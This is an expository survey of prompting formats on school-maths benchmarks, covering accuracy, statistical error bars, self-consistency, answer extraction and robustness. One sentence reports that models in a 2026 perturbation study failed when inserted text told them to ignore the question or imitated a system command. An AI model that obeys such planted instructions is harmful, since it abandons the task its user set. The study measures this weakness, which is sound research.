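# Zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting on school mathematics: accuracy, errors and reliability

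## The four prompt formats and the problems used to test them

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A selection rule picks one token, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added to the text. The prompt is the text a person supplies at the start, and the reply is everything the model adds. Each token of the reply depends on the prompt and on the reply so far.

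The same model can reply differently to different prompts, which made prompting attractive once models grew large. The older method, fine-tuning, trains a copy of the model on many examples of one task. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a few solved examples in the prompt can often do the same job, so one model can serve many tasks without a training set. School word problems became a common way to compare prompts because the answer is usually a single number that a program can mark, and many problems need several small calculations that the model can either write down or skip.

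### Two choices, four formats

The four formats differ in whether the prompt includes exemplars and whether the reply includes working or only the final answer. Exemplars are solved problems placed before the problem the model has to answer. Researchers call the working a chain of thought (CoT).

| | Direct answer | Working, then the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **No exemplars** | Zero-shot prompting | Zero-shot CoT |
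| **Exemplars** | Answer-only few-shot prompting | Few-shot CoT (worked examples) |

A "shot" is one exemplar, so an eight-shot prompt holds eight solved problems.

If 3 cups of flour make 12 biscuits, how many cups make 20? One biscuit takes 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25 cup, so 20 biscuits take 20 × 0.25 = 5 cups. The examples below show this ratio problem in all four formats, each with a correct reply. The two few-shot prompts use a single exemplar about paint.

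| Format | Prompt | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3 cups of flour make 12 biscuits. How many cups make 20 biscuits? Give only the final answer. | 5 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 3 cups of flour make 12 biscuits. How many cups make 20 biscuits? Let's think step by step. | One biscuit takes 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25 cup. 20 biscuits take 20 × 0.25 = 5 cups. The answer is 5. |
| Answer-only few-shot | 2 litres of paint cover 10 square metres. How many litres cover 35 square metres? The answer is 7. 3 cups of flour make 12 biscuits. How many cups make 20 biscuits? | The answer is 5. |
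| Few-shot CoT | 2 litres of paint cover 10 square metres. How many litres cover 35 square metres? One square metre takes 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 litre. 35 square metres take 35 × 0.2 = 7 litres. The answer is 7. 3 cups of flour make 12 biscuits. How many cups make 20 biscuits? | One biscuit takes 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25 cup. 20 biscuits take 20 × 0.25 = 5 cups. The answer is 5. |

The exemplar in the few-shot CoT prompt shows the steps, and the model continues in the same manner without an instruction to do so. In practice, prompts usually contain more than one exemplar. Wei and colleagues wrote eight by hand and reused them on every set of word problems they tried except a multiple-choice one.

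Zero-shot CoT relies on an instruction instead. The phrase in the table comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which used it unchanged on arithmetic, logic puzzles and commonsense questions. The model ran twice. The first run produced the working. The prompt for the second run included that working and ended with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that the model would finish with a number a program could read. Few-shot prompts can do without the second run, because every exemplar ends in the same fixed phrase and the model tends to copy it.

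The plain zero-shot format is hard to pin down because a recent model may not answer directly even when given only the question. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, gave grade-school problems to 29 fairly small models with no instruction about working, and nearly every reply was longer than the few words an answer needs. The last sentence of the zero-shot prompt above is there for this reason, though many models ignore it some of the time.

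The term "few-shot" causes more confusion, because authors use it both for exemplars that give only answers and for exemplars that show the working. Kojima and colleagues describe chain-of-thought prompting as "an instance of few-shot prompting", yet the rows labelled "Few-Shot" in their results are answer-only. Wei and colleagues call the answer-only version "standard prompting", and the "five-shot prompting" of Ariel and colleagues is also answer-only. A claim that few-shot prompting helps or hurts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the exemplars contained. With the same eight exemplar questions and the same 2022 model, Kojima and colleagues measured 15.6% accuracy when the exemplars gave only answers and 48.7% when they showed the working.

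### The test sets

Those two percentages are scores on GSM8K, the problem set used most in this literature. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built it at OpenAI and described it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It contains about 8,500 problems composed by paid writers, with 1,319 set aside for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and none goes beyond early algebra. Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. She bakes 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, or 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6. The arithmetic is easy, and the difficulty lies in reading the story correctly and sometimes in supplying a fact it leaves out, here that a dozen is twelve.

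Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems contain serious errors, and one of the three samples they printed has a wrong answer. Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people drink 3 cans each, two drink 4 and one drinks 5, which comes to 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 cans, so 14 of the 36 are left. The printed solution adds an extra 3 to the cans drunk and gets 11 left. A program that marks against the printed answer would count 14 as wrong, so a perfect score on GSM8K would not mean that every answer was correct.

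MAWPS is older and easier. Its 2,373 problems are drawn from earlier sets, and a single score averages over subsets of quite different difficulty. The easiest subset is SingleOp, which has one operation per problem, and there Wei and colleagues found that worked examples brought a very small gain or a loss. Every problem in MultiArith, another subset, needs more than one operation. Its 600 problems come from *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems* (2016), which sorts them into six groups of 100 by the pair of operations required: addition followed by subtraction, the reverse, and addition or subtraction combined with multiplication or division. A problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more would belong in the subtraction-then-addition group. The biscuit problem would fit none of the six, because it needs a division and then a multiplication, so a good MultiArith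 score is poor evidence about ratio problems.

High scores on MAWPS are also too easy to get. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, took solvers trained on such problems and deleted the question from each test item, leaving only the story. The best solver still got 77.7% of MAWPS right. A simpler solver that could not see word order got 77.9%. Both had learned that certain words and story patterns usually go with certain equations. These were small, purpose-trained programs, not the large language models people prompt today, but the weakness is in the problems, so any model might exploit it.

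Patel and colleagues wrote SVAMP in response. They took 100 elementary problems and changed each in small ways that a solver relying on surface patterns would miss. Suppose Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3, leaving Jack with 5. If the question is about Mary instead, the answer is 8. If Mary gives Jack 3 pens, he has 11. Reordering the original sentences leaves the answer at 5. The full set has 1,000 problems, and *MMTM* (2022), a paper that uses SVAMP to test a solver, counts nine kinds of variation.

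Sources differ slightly on how many steps SVAMP problems need. The sample problems that Patel and colleagues print need one or two operations and are at fourth-grade level or below, but Kojima and colleagues list SVAMP among the sets that require multi-step reasoning. Kojima's results fit the shorter count better, since asking for step-by-step working added 61 percentage points on MultiArith and about 3 on SVAMP. SVAMP is best treated as a test of careful reading and GSM8K as the test of long solutions.

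### Three kinds of model

A prompt's effect depends on the model's training. A base model, such as the original GPT-3 of 2020, has learned only to continue text. If the prompt is a bare exam question, a likely continuation is another exam question, since exam questions often follow one another on a page. Exemplars, or an opening such as "The answer is", make an answer more likely to come next and indicate what form it should take.

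An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests, so it can act on "give only the final answer" or "think step by step" without an exemplar. The model labels in 2022 results don't always show which models had this training. Wei and colleagues note that the models they list as GPT-3 were presumably InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. Kojima's experiments include the original GPT-3 as a separate family.

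A reasoning model goes further and writes long working before it replies, whatever the prompt looks like. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, this working can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, and the user pays for it without seeing it. The left-hand column of the grid barely applies to such a model, because a request for the final answer alone shortens the visible reply but usually doesn't stop the model from doing its hidden working first. Some models have a setting that switches the long working on or off, and with it off they behave much like ordinary instruction-tuned models.

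### Where things stand in late 2026

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extended the trend of their fine-tuned models and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to solve 80% of the GSM8K problems. The largest GPT-3 has less than one fifty-thousandth as many.

The strongest models of late 2026 almost certainly score near the maximum on GSM8K. The evidence is strong but indirect, because their published scores tend to be on much harder tests. LiteLLM, a company whose software passes requests on to many models, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test far beyond school mathematics. A model that can do that should have little trouble with GSM8K's word problems. Those problems have been public since 2021 and may have been in the models' training data, so researchers commissioned GSM1k, a new set matched to GSM8K in difficulty and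 number of steps. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting leaked test questions, reports that leading model families show little or no drop on the new problems, so memorization does not seem to explain their high GSM8K scores.

When scores are that high, no prompt can add much. Ariel and colleagues tested the three conditions closest to the zero-shot row of the grid on Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship, with its reasoning mode switched off. On 100 GSM8K questions, the model scored 1.4 points higher when it worked step by step than when it was asked for only the answer, and 6.1 points higher than when the researchers began its answer and cut it off after a few words. The small gain is more likely to mean that the model had little room to improve than that written steps are no use to it, because it was the most accurate of the 36 models tested under all three conditions.

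This comparison is no longer possible in this form for several flagships, because their developers have removed the option to turn thinking off. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 as always thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists effort settings only from low to max. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, users cannot disable thinking in Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the Claude models decide how much to think on each request, and Anthropic warns that they may skip thinking on simple ones, so they may still answer an easy word problem without any working.

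Cheaper models from the same companies give users more control over reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 still accepts requests with thinking disabled, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, a model built for speed, has a reasoning setting of "none".

Prompt format now matters most for base models, models run with reasoning off to save time or money, and especially small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ariel and colleagues compared 29 of these small open-weight models, none with more than 35 billion parameters. In the third of them that benefited most, step-by-step working raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 69 percentage points.

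## What makes a result reliable

A gain of 69 points is too large to be luck. Most of the gains that researchers report for newer models are a few points or less, and whether to trust a gain that small depends on what "reliable" means. It can mean at least four things: that a model is accurate on average, that it gives the same answer each time someone asks the same question, that it stays accurate when someone rewords the prompt, and that it stays accurate when the names or numbers in the problem change. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a program that answered "5" to every question would be perfectly repeatable but nearly always wrong.

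### Average accuracy

Suppose a model solves 90% of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K. A different 1,319 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool that nobody sees, and asks how far the score is likely to lie from the model's accuracy on the whole pool. The usual measure is the standard error. When every answer is either right or wrong, it is

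√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. Here that is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,319) = 0.0083, or 0.83 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the score is 90% plus or minus about 1.6 points. On a test of only 100 questions, the same 90% would be uncertain by almost 6 points either way.

A gain of 0.2 percentage points on GSM8K is about three questions. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that worked examples beat zero-shot CoT by about that much in a few of their settings, and they reasonably attributed the difference to chance.

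The interval around a single score, however, is unsuitable for comparing two formats. Suppose zero-shot CoT solves 1,187 of the 1,319 questions (90.0%) and few-shot CoT solves 1,207 (91.5%). If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, their errors would combine, and the 1.5-point gain would be uncertain by about 2.2 points either way, so there could easily be no real gain.

Both formats were tested on the same questions, most of which were easy for both or hard for both. Only the questions that one format got right and the other got wrong help show which is better. If there were 80 of these, and the format with worked examples got 50 of them right and 30 wrong, the standard error of the gain would be √(80 − 20²/1,319)/1,319, or 0.68 points. The 95% interval would be 1.5 plus or minus 1.3 points, which excludes zero. If there were 200, split 110 to 90, the gain would still be 1.5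 points, but the interval would be plus or minus 2.1, which includes zero. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a paper reports only the two percentages. Miller recommends comparing results question by question whenever two scores come from the same test.

The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. MGSM, a test of grade-school mathematics in several languages, has 2,500 questions, but they are versions of only 250 problems in different languages. A model that misunderstands a problem in English will probably misunderstand it in French too. Miller computed a standard error of 0.86 points for one score when treating all 2,500 questions as separate, and 1.62 after allowing for the translations. The same mistake is possible whenever researchers make many versions of a few problems.

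### Asking the same question again

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply every time. Sampling picks each token at random according to the probabilities, so replies vary. The temperature setting controls how much they vary. At low temperatures, sampling nearly always picks the most probable token, and raising the temperature makes it pick less probable tokens more often.

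Users can't always choose the temperature. Many reasoning models used in the experiments for *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) accepted only a temperature of 1. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a check that sent the same prompt to a model twice. On logic puzzles, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 gave the same answer both times in only about 95% of cases.

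Even a highly accurate model can be inconsistent. If a model has a 95% chance of solving a problem on each try and the tries are independent, the chance that ten tries all succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Someone who used the model to mark ten pupils' answers to that problem, having it solve the problem afresh for each one, would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer.

That calculation assumes the model has a 95% chance of solving one particular question. A model could also score 95% on a whole test by always solving the same 95 questions in 100 and never solving the other five, which would make its results perfectly repeatable. The score alone doesn't show which is the case, so repeatability has to be measured by asking the same questions again. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) did this in *GSM-SEM* with variants of GSM8K, running each model at least five times on every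 question and averaging the results.

Asking each question more than once also makes the average score less variable, but only up to a point, because the score still depends on which questions happen to be in the test. In an example of Miller's, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats cuts it by more than two thirds.

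Miller advises against switching to greedy decoding to remove randomness with less computation, because it can change the score itself. For example, if a model's chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one third and one, sampled answers are right two thirds of the time on average. Greedy decoding always picks the likelier answer, so it gets every question with a chance above one half right and the rest wrong, and scores three quarters. In practice the shift may be small. When Ariel and colleagues replaced greedy decoding with sampling at a temperature of 0.7 for five models on competition mathematics, the gains from step-by-step working changed by less than a point.

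### Self-consistency

Variation between replies can also be useful. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, gave models the usual eight worked examples, sampled many solutions to each question and took the most common final answer, ignoring the working. They called this self-consistency.

Choosing the most common answer from several attempts can be more reliable than using a single attempt. If each of five independent attempts has a 70% chance of being right, at least three are right 84% of the time. The advantage can be larger because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Two correct answers out of five are enough if the three wrong ones are all different.

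In one example, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile ride, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the problem is to find the distance between the stops. The greedy solution from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40 miles. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer of 25 miles by different routes. One calculated 60 − 20 − 15, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

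With 40 sampled solutions per question, PaLM's accuracy rose from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4% on GSM8K, and from 79.0% to 86.6% on SVAMP. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, from the same period, rose from 60.1% to 78.0% on GSM8K. The method also worked without exemplars, raising PaLM's zero-shot CoT accuracy from 43.0% to 69.2%. The gain was smallest for the weakest model, which rose from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues also tried shuffling the order of the exemplars 40 times and voting over the greedy answers. On another model, this added about 2 points while sampling added nearly 11, so variety in the solutions mattered more than variety in the prompts.

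Real errors are not independent, which limits how much voting can help. If a model always solves 70% of questions and never solves the rest, five tries are no better than one. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time, a vote among five tries picks that answer 68% of the time, which is worse than a single try. Voting helps on questions where the model gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong answer.

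Wang and colleagues found that accuracy closely tracked the share of solutions that agreed with the most common answer, so a narrow majority is a reason to doubt the answer. The model's own probabilities were much less useful. PaLM assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions, and weighting the votes by those probabilities did no better than counting them equally.

These results are from 2022. The strongest models now make few errors on GSM8K that voting could correct, and generating 40 solutions still takes about 40 times as much computation as generating one. Wang and colleagues suggested starting with five or ten solutions, which gave most of the gain.

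### Rewording the prompt

The effect of wording depends heavily on the model. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, cites earlier work in which format changes alone moved accuracy by up to 76 points on a single task. Golsefid altered 100 GSM8K problems in graded steps, with automatic checks that the correct answer stayed the same. The changes included paraphrases, typing errors and odd layouts. Of the four models tested, which dated from 2024 and 2025, the stronger ones handled these changes well. All four did badly when the added text contradicted the task, for example by telling the model to ignore the question or by imitating a system command.

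Singh and colleagues found a similar tolerance in 14 newer models and settings, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Paraphrasing GSM8K questions had effects on accuracy ranging from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 2.5 points.

Smaller and older models are more sensitive to changes in the prompt, and the wording of the worked examples can matter as much as the wording of the question. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reworded the solutions in a standard set of eight worked examples without changing the mathematics. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, then lost a good deal of accuracy and often returned an empty answer. Because of effects like these, Ariel and colleagues averaged the gain of each of their small open-weight models over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates, some of them repeated.

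A lower score after rewording doesn't always mean worse mathematics. It can come from the marking. A program has to find the final answer in the model's reply before it can compare it with the correct one, and the rule it follows is called answer extraction. Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is". Another common rule takes the last number in the reply. Consider the biscuit problem again, where the correct answer is 5 cups, and suppose a model replies:

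"Each biscuit takes 0.25 cup, so 20 biscuits take 5 cups. That is 2 cups more than you need for 12."

The reply is correct, but the program marks it wrong because it takes the last number, 12, as the answer. The rule that searches for "The answer is" finds no match. The last-number rule can also mark wrong answers as correct. If the correct answer is 5, it would give full marks to "You need 6 cups, not 5".

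Answer extraction affects comparisons of formats because exemplars teach a model how to end its reply as well as how to solve the problem. A format that makes replies easier for a machine to read will score higher even if the mathematics is no better, and Cheng and colleagues found that this explained part of the apparent advantage of worked examples on GSM8K. Better marking can reduce the problem. Singh and colleagues added a language model as a second marker because fixed rules sometimes missed valid answers. Ariel and colleagues scored replies twice, once strictly and once accepting correct answers in the wrong format. Human raters who checked the answers accepted only by the lenient marking agreed with it 98.1% of the time.

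### Changing the problem

The best-known test of the fourth kind of reliability is *GSM-Symbolic*. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates, with blanks for names and numbers, and conditions that kept the answers sensible. Filling in each template 50 times gave 5,000 questions, or 50 versions of the same 100-question test. They then ran 25 models on these questions with eight worked examples, using greedy decoding wherever the model allowed it.

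Mirzadeh and colleagues also made harder versions of the questions. Some added one or two conditions, such as a further price change and a discount in a question about the cost of a phone call. Others added a fact that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both models whose replies they printed subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

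| Accuracy (%) | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant fact added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names in a problem did little harm to accuracy, but changing the numbers did more. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

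GSM-Symbolic also tested whether exemplars could restore the accuracy that models lost when a question contained an irrelevant fact. In one version, the prompt held eight solved variants of the same question with different numbers and without the irrelevant fact, so a model could have copied the method line by line. Accuracy barely changed for most of the models shown, though a few that were weaker on ordinary questions improved a great deal. In another version, the eight exemplars were different questions that each contained an irrelevant fact, with solutions that ignored it. Llama 3 8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

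#### Is the drop real?

The evidence that changing names and numbers lowers accuracy is weaker than the paper suggests. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post by Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov, reanalysed the published scores. When each model was analysed separately, only 3 of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions than on the originals, and one did significantly better. The error bars are wide because there were only 100 original questions. Across all the models, there was some evidence of a general decline, but not much.

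They also disagreed that the variation in scores between the 50 versions was surprising. Gemma 2 9B's scores on its best and worst versions were more than 12 points apart, but chance alone would produce a spread like that. If each answer independently had a 79% chance of being correct, scores on 100-question tests would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Gemma's was only 3.0, probably because some templates are nearly always easy for the model and others nearly always hard.

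Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the coin toss is the wrong standard. Whatever names appear in a question, a pupil should get it right every time or wrong every time, depending on whether they understand it. They accepted that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. In their data, however, Gemma 2 9B often solved some renamed versions of a question and failed others. That is a failure of consistency, whatever one concludes about reasoning and whether or not average accuracy fell.

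Długosz and colleagues went further by running 20 of the open-weight models again and allowing each template to have its own difficulty in the analysis. This is close to the question-by-question comparison that Miller recommends, and it detected more significant drops, in 8 of the 20 models before correcting for having run 20 tests. However, the new questions contain larger numbers than the originals. Ivanova and colleagues noted that one template's original question had a total of 62 toys, but its new totals run from 100 to 500, so the template can't generate the original question. After Długosz and colleagues controlled for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer significant in about half of the eight models.

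Arithmetic errors could account for around 2 of the 8 points that Gemma 2 9B lost on the new versions of GSM8K, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic was too easy to matter. The model got 98.9% of its written calculations right on the original questions and 98.3% on the new versions. At those rates, all the calculations in a four-calculation solution would be correct 95.7% and 93.4% of the time, respectively. The rest of the drop needs another explanation, such as the original questions having been in the training data.

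Using a program to do the arithmetic doesn't guarantee a reliable result. In tests by Długosz and colleagues, asking models to write a short program removed the effect of larger numbers. But *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that a code-writing method was less robust to new names and numbers than ordinary written steps. If a model misreads the story, its program will do the wrong calculation, even if the arithmetic is correct.

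#### The irrelevant facts

The drop caused by irrelevant facts is far larger than the error bars can explain, and Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that it was significant for every model. The dispute is about the questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released them, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes an attempt from March 2026 to build a similar set. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 irrelevant facts, but GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them to be truly irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a remark that an item had been on sale last month at a different price.

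On the unfiltered questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost the same drop as in 2024. On the 117 that passed the filter, they lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. That is too few questions to rule out a loss of a few points, but enough to rule out a loss of 30. The two models used as judges often disagreed about what counted as irrelevant, but the result held with either judge.

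So a large part of the original drop may reflect ambiguous questions. One of the published examples asks how much more 10 sourdough loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". Leaving out the donated items is an understandable mistake. But some failures were on clear questions. When asked what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year, o1-preview used last year's prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

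#### Newer models

Models from 2025 still lose a little accuracy when a problem's names and numbers are changed. Singh and colleagues tested their 14 models and settings on GSM-Symbolic without exemplars and found accuracy between about 0.5 and 3.5 points lower than on GSM8K. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort lost 1.3 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.9.

They then changed the stories more thoroughly while keeping the numbers and the answer, so that a question about spreading bacteria might become one about a spreading rumour. Accuracy on the new questions was 2.6 to 6.8 points lower than on GSM8K. When they rewrote the GSM-Symbolic questions in the same way, accuracy fell by about 7 to 11 points.

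Those larger figures probably overstate the effect. Singh and colleagues kept every rewritten question on which three other models gave a mix of right and wrong answers, but discarded many on which all three agreed. This favours harder questions, and the original GSM8K questions were not filtered this way. Human reviewers checked every question in the final sets, so faulty rewrites are unlikely to explain much of the loss in accuracy. The pattern was the same with eight worked examples in the prompt as with none.

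## Why writing out the steps raises accuracy

Letting a model write out its steps has usually changed accuracy far more than giving it solved questions to imitate. Kojima and colleagues tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, on GSM8K. It scored 10.4% when it answered directly, 15.6% when given eight examples that showed only the final answer, and 40.7% when given no examples but prompted with "Let's think step by step".

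Writing out the steps probably raises accuracy because of how a language model produces text. For each new token, the model passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer transforms the output of the one below it, and the top layer produces the probabilities for the next token. The number of layers is the same for hard and easy problems.

A direct answer to the biscuit problem is the single token "5". Before producing it, the model has to work out that one biscuit takes 0.25 cup and then multiply by 20. It can do some of this while processing the prompt, but the question comes at the end, so most of the calculation has to fit into very few passes through the layers. The 0.25 exists only inside the network, and the model has to compute it early enough for a later layer to use.

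Longer final answers don't help much. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the answer 1854 consists of two tokens, "185" and "4". The first token contains three of the four digits, so the model must nearly finish the calculation before it writes anything.

When the model writes "3 ÷ 12 = 0.25" first, the 0.25 becomes part of the text it processes for every later token, and only 20 × 0.25 is left to calculate. A problem with more steps also gets a longer reply, so the model makes more passes and does more computation. Theoretical work cited by Sprague and colleagues supports this account, finding that writing intermediate tokens fundamentally expands what this kind of network can compute.

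### The 2022 experiments

Wei and colleagues compared their eight hand-written worked examples with examples that gave only the answers, on models with 350 million to 540 billion parameters. The table shows some of their results. SingleOp problems need one operation, MultiArith problems need more than one, and GSM8K problems need the most.

| Model | Parameters | SingleOp (%), answers only → with steps | MultiArith (%), answers only → with steps | GSM8K (%), answers only → with steps |
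|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (instruction-tuned) | 6.7 billion | 13.5 → 3.9 | 4.5 → 2.8 | 4.0 → 2.4 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 41.8 → 46.6 | 4.2 → 15.8 | 4.9 → 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 87.9 → 85.6 | 7.3 → 73.7 | 9.6 → 29.9 |
| GPT-3 (instruction-tuned) | 175 billion | 90.9 → 88.8 | 33.8 → 91.7 | 15.6 → 46.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 94.1 → 94.1 | 42.2 → 94.7 | 17.9 → 56.9 |

The best-known result is PaLM's rise from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K when it wrote out the steps. (Kojima and colleagues give the second number as 58.1% in their introduction, but their results table has 56.9%.) On SingleOp, the same model scored 94.1% with or without the steps, as the one-pass explanation predicts, because a problem with one operation has no intermediate result to write down. MultiArith problems often need only two operations, and writing out the steps more than doubled PaLM's accuracy on them.

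Increasing model size alone did little to improve direct answers to long problems. The largest PaLM had nearly 70 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet its direct answers on GSM8K were only 13 percentage points more accurate. When the models wrote out the steps, the difference was almost 53 points.

Writing out steps doesn't help a model that can't carry out each one. All seven models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse on GSM8K with worked examples, though none fell by more than about 2 points because their accuracy was already so low. PaLM 8B did gain slightly on the other four test sets. According to Wei and colleagues, the small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, were weak at arithmetic, and often never reached a final answer that a program could read.

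Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting needed a model of roughly 100 billion parameters, but in their own results the steps tripled the GSM8K accuracy of PaLM 62B. Sprague and colleagues later found a large gain in Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model about the size of the smallest PaLM. Its GSM8K accuracy rose from 18.5% with direct answers to 85.4% with steps. Size was evidently a proxy for skills that later training could give to much smaller models.

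Wei and colleagues also tested how much arithmetic errors lowered accuracy when models wrote out their steps. A Python program recalculated the equations in each solution and carried the corrected results into later steps. On GSM8K, this raised PaLM 540B's accuracy only from 56.9% to 58.6%, and GPT-3's from 46.9% to 49.6%. Most of the remaining wrong answers must have come from misreading the story or choosing the wrong steps. Arithmetic errors mattered more for weaker models. On SVAMP, the program raised the accuracy of UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, from 12.5% to 28.3%.

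### Three rival explanations

The worked examples might have raised accuracy even if the model wasn't using the steps, so Wei and colleagues ran three ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see whether it still works. Each kept the example questions and changed what came with the answers. These are the results for LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters.

| What the exemplars showed | GSM8K (%) | SVAMP (%) | MAWPS (%) |
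|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 43.2 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 50.1 |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1 | 30.7 | 43.6 |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 57.9 |

Writing only the equation brought most of the gain from writing out the steps on SVAMP, where the words around it added little, but it brought no gain on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues think the stories in GSM8K are too complicated to turn into an equation in one step.

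In one example, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the next 20. When LaMDA wrote only an equation, it wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, which takes 25% of the minutes instead of the points, and gave the answer as 6. When it wrote the steps in words, it calculated the second score as 4 × 1.25 = 5 and added the two scores to get the correct answer, 9. The first equation also equals 9, so LaMDA had made an arithmetic error as well as misreading the problem, and a calculator would have given the right answer despite the wrong method.

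Each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, so a longer reply might raise accuracy whatever it contains. In a test of this idea, the exemplars showed a row of dots as long as the equation would have been. Accuracy stayed about the same as with direct answers, so the content of the extra tokens matters, at least for a model that hasn't been trained to use dots.

When the worked examples put the steps after the answer, the accuracy gain disappeared on GSM8K and almost disappeared on the other two sets. This is the most direct evidence for the one-pass explanation, in which the steps help by serving as input to the answer. If the examples worked by prompting the model to use relevant knowledge, for instance by making it more likely to treat the question as arithmetic, it shouldn't matter whether the steps come before or after the answer.

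*Post-Reasoning* (2026) complicates the last of these. It has the model give its answer first and then justify it, which made direct answers more accurate in about 85% of the settings tested across 13 models. Because the answers came before any written steps, something else must have helped, perhaps a change in how the model processes a question when the prompt demands a justification. However, the 85% figure measures how often accuracy rose, not by how much, so most of the benefit on long problems could still come from steps written before the answer.

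The gain also didn't depend on one author's way of writing the examples, since solutions by other people beat answer-only exemplars too.

### Asking for steps without examples

Kojima and colleagues showed that a model can write useful steps without seeing worked examples, a question the ablations leave open. Their zero-shot CoT procedure runs the model twice, first with the cue "Let's think step by step" to get the working, then with a second cue to get the final answer.

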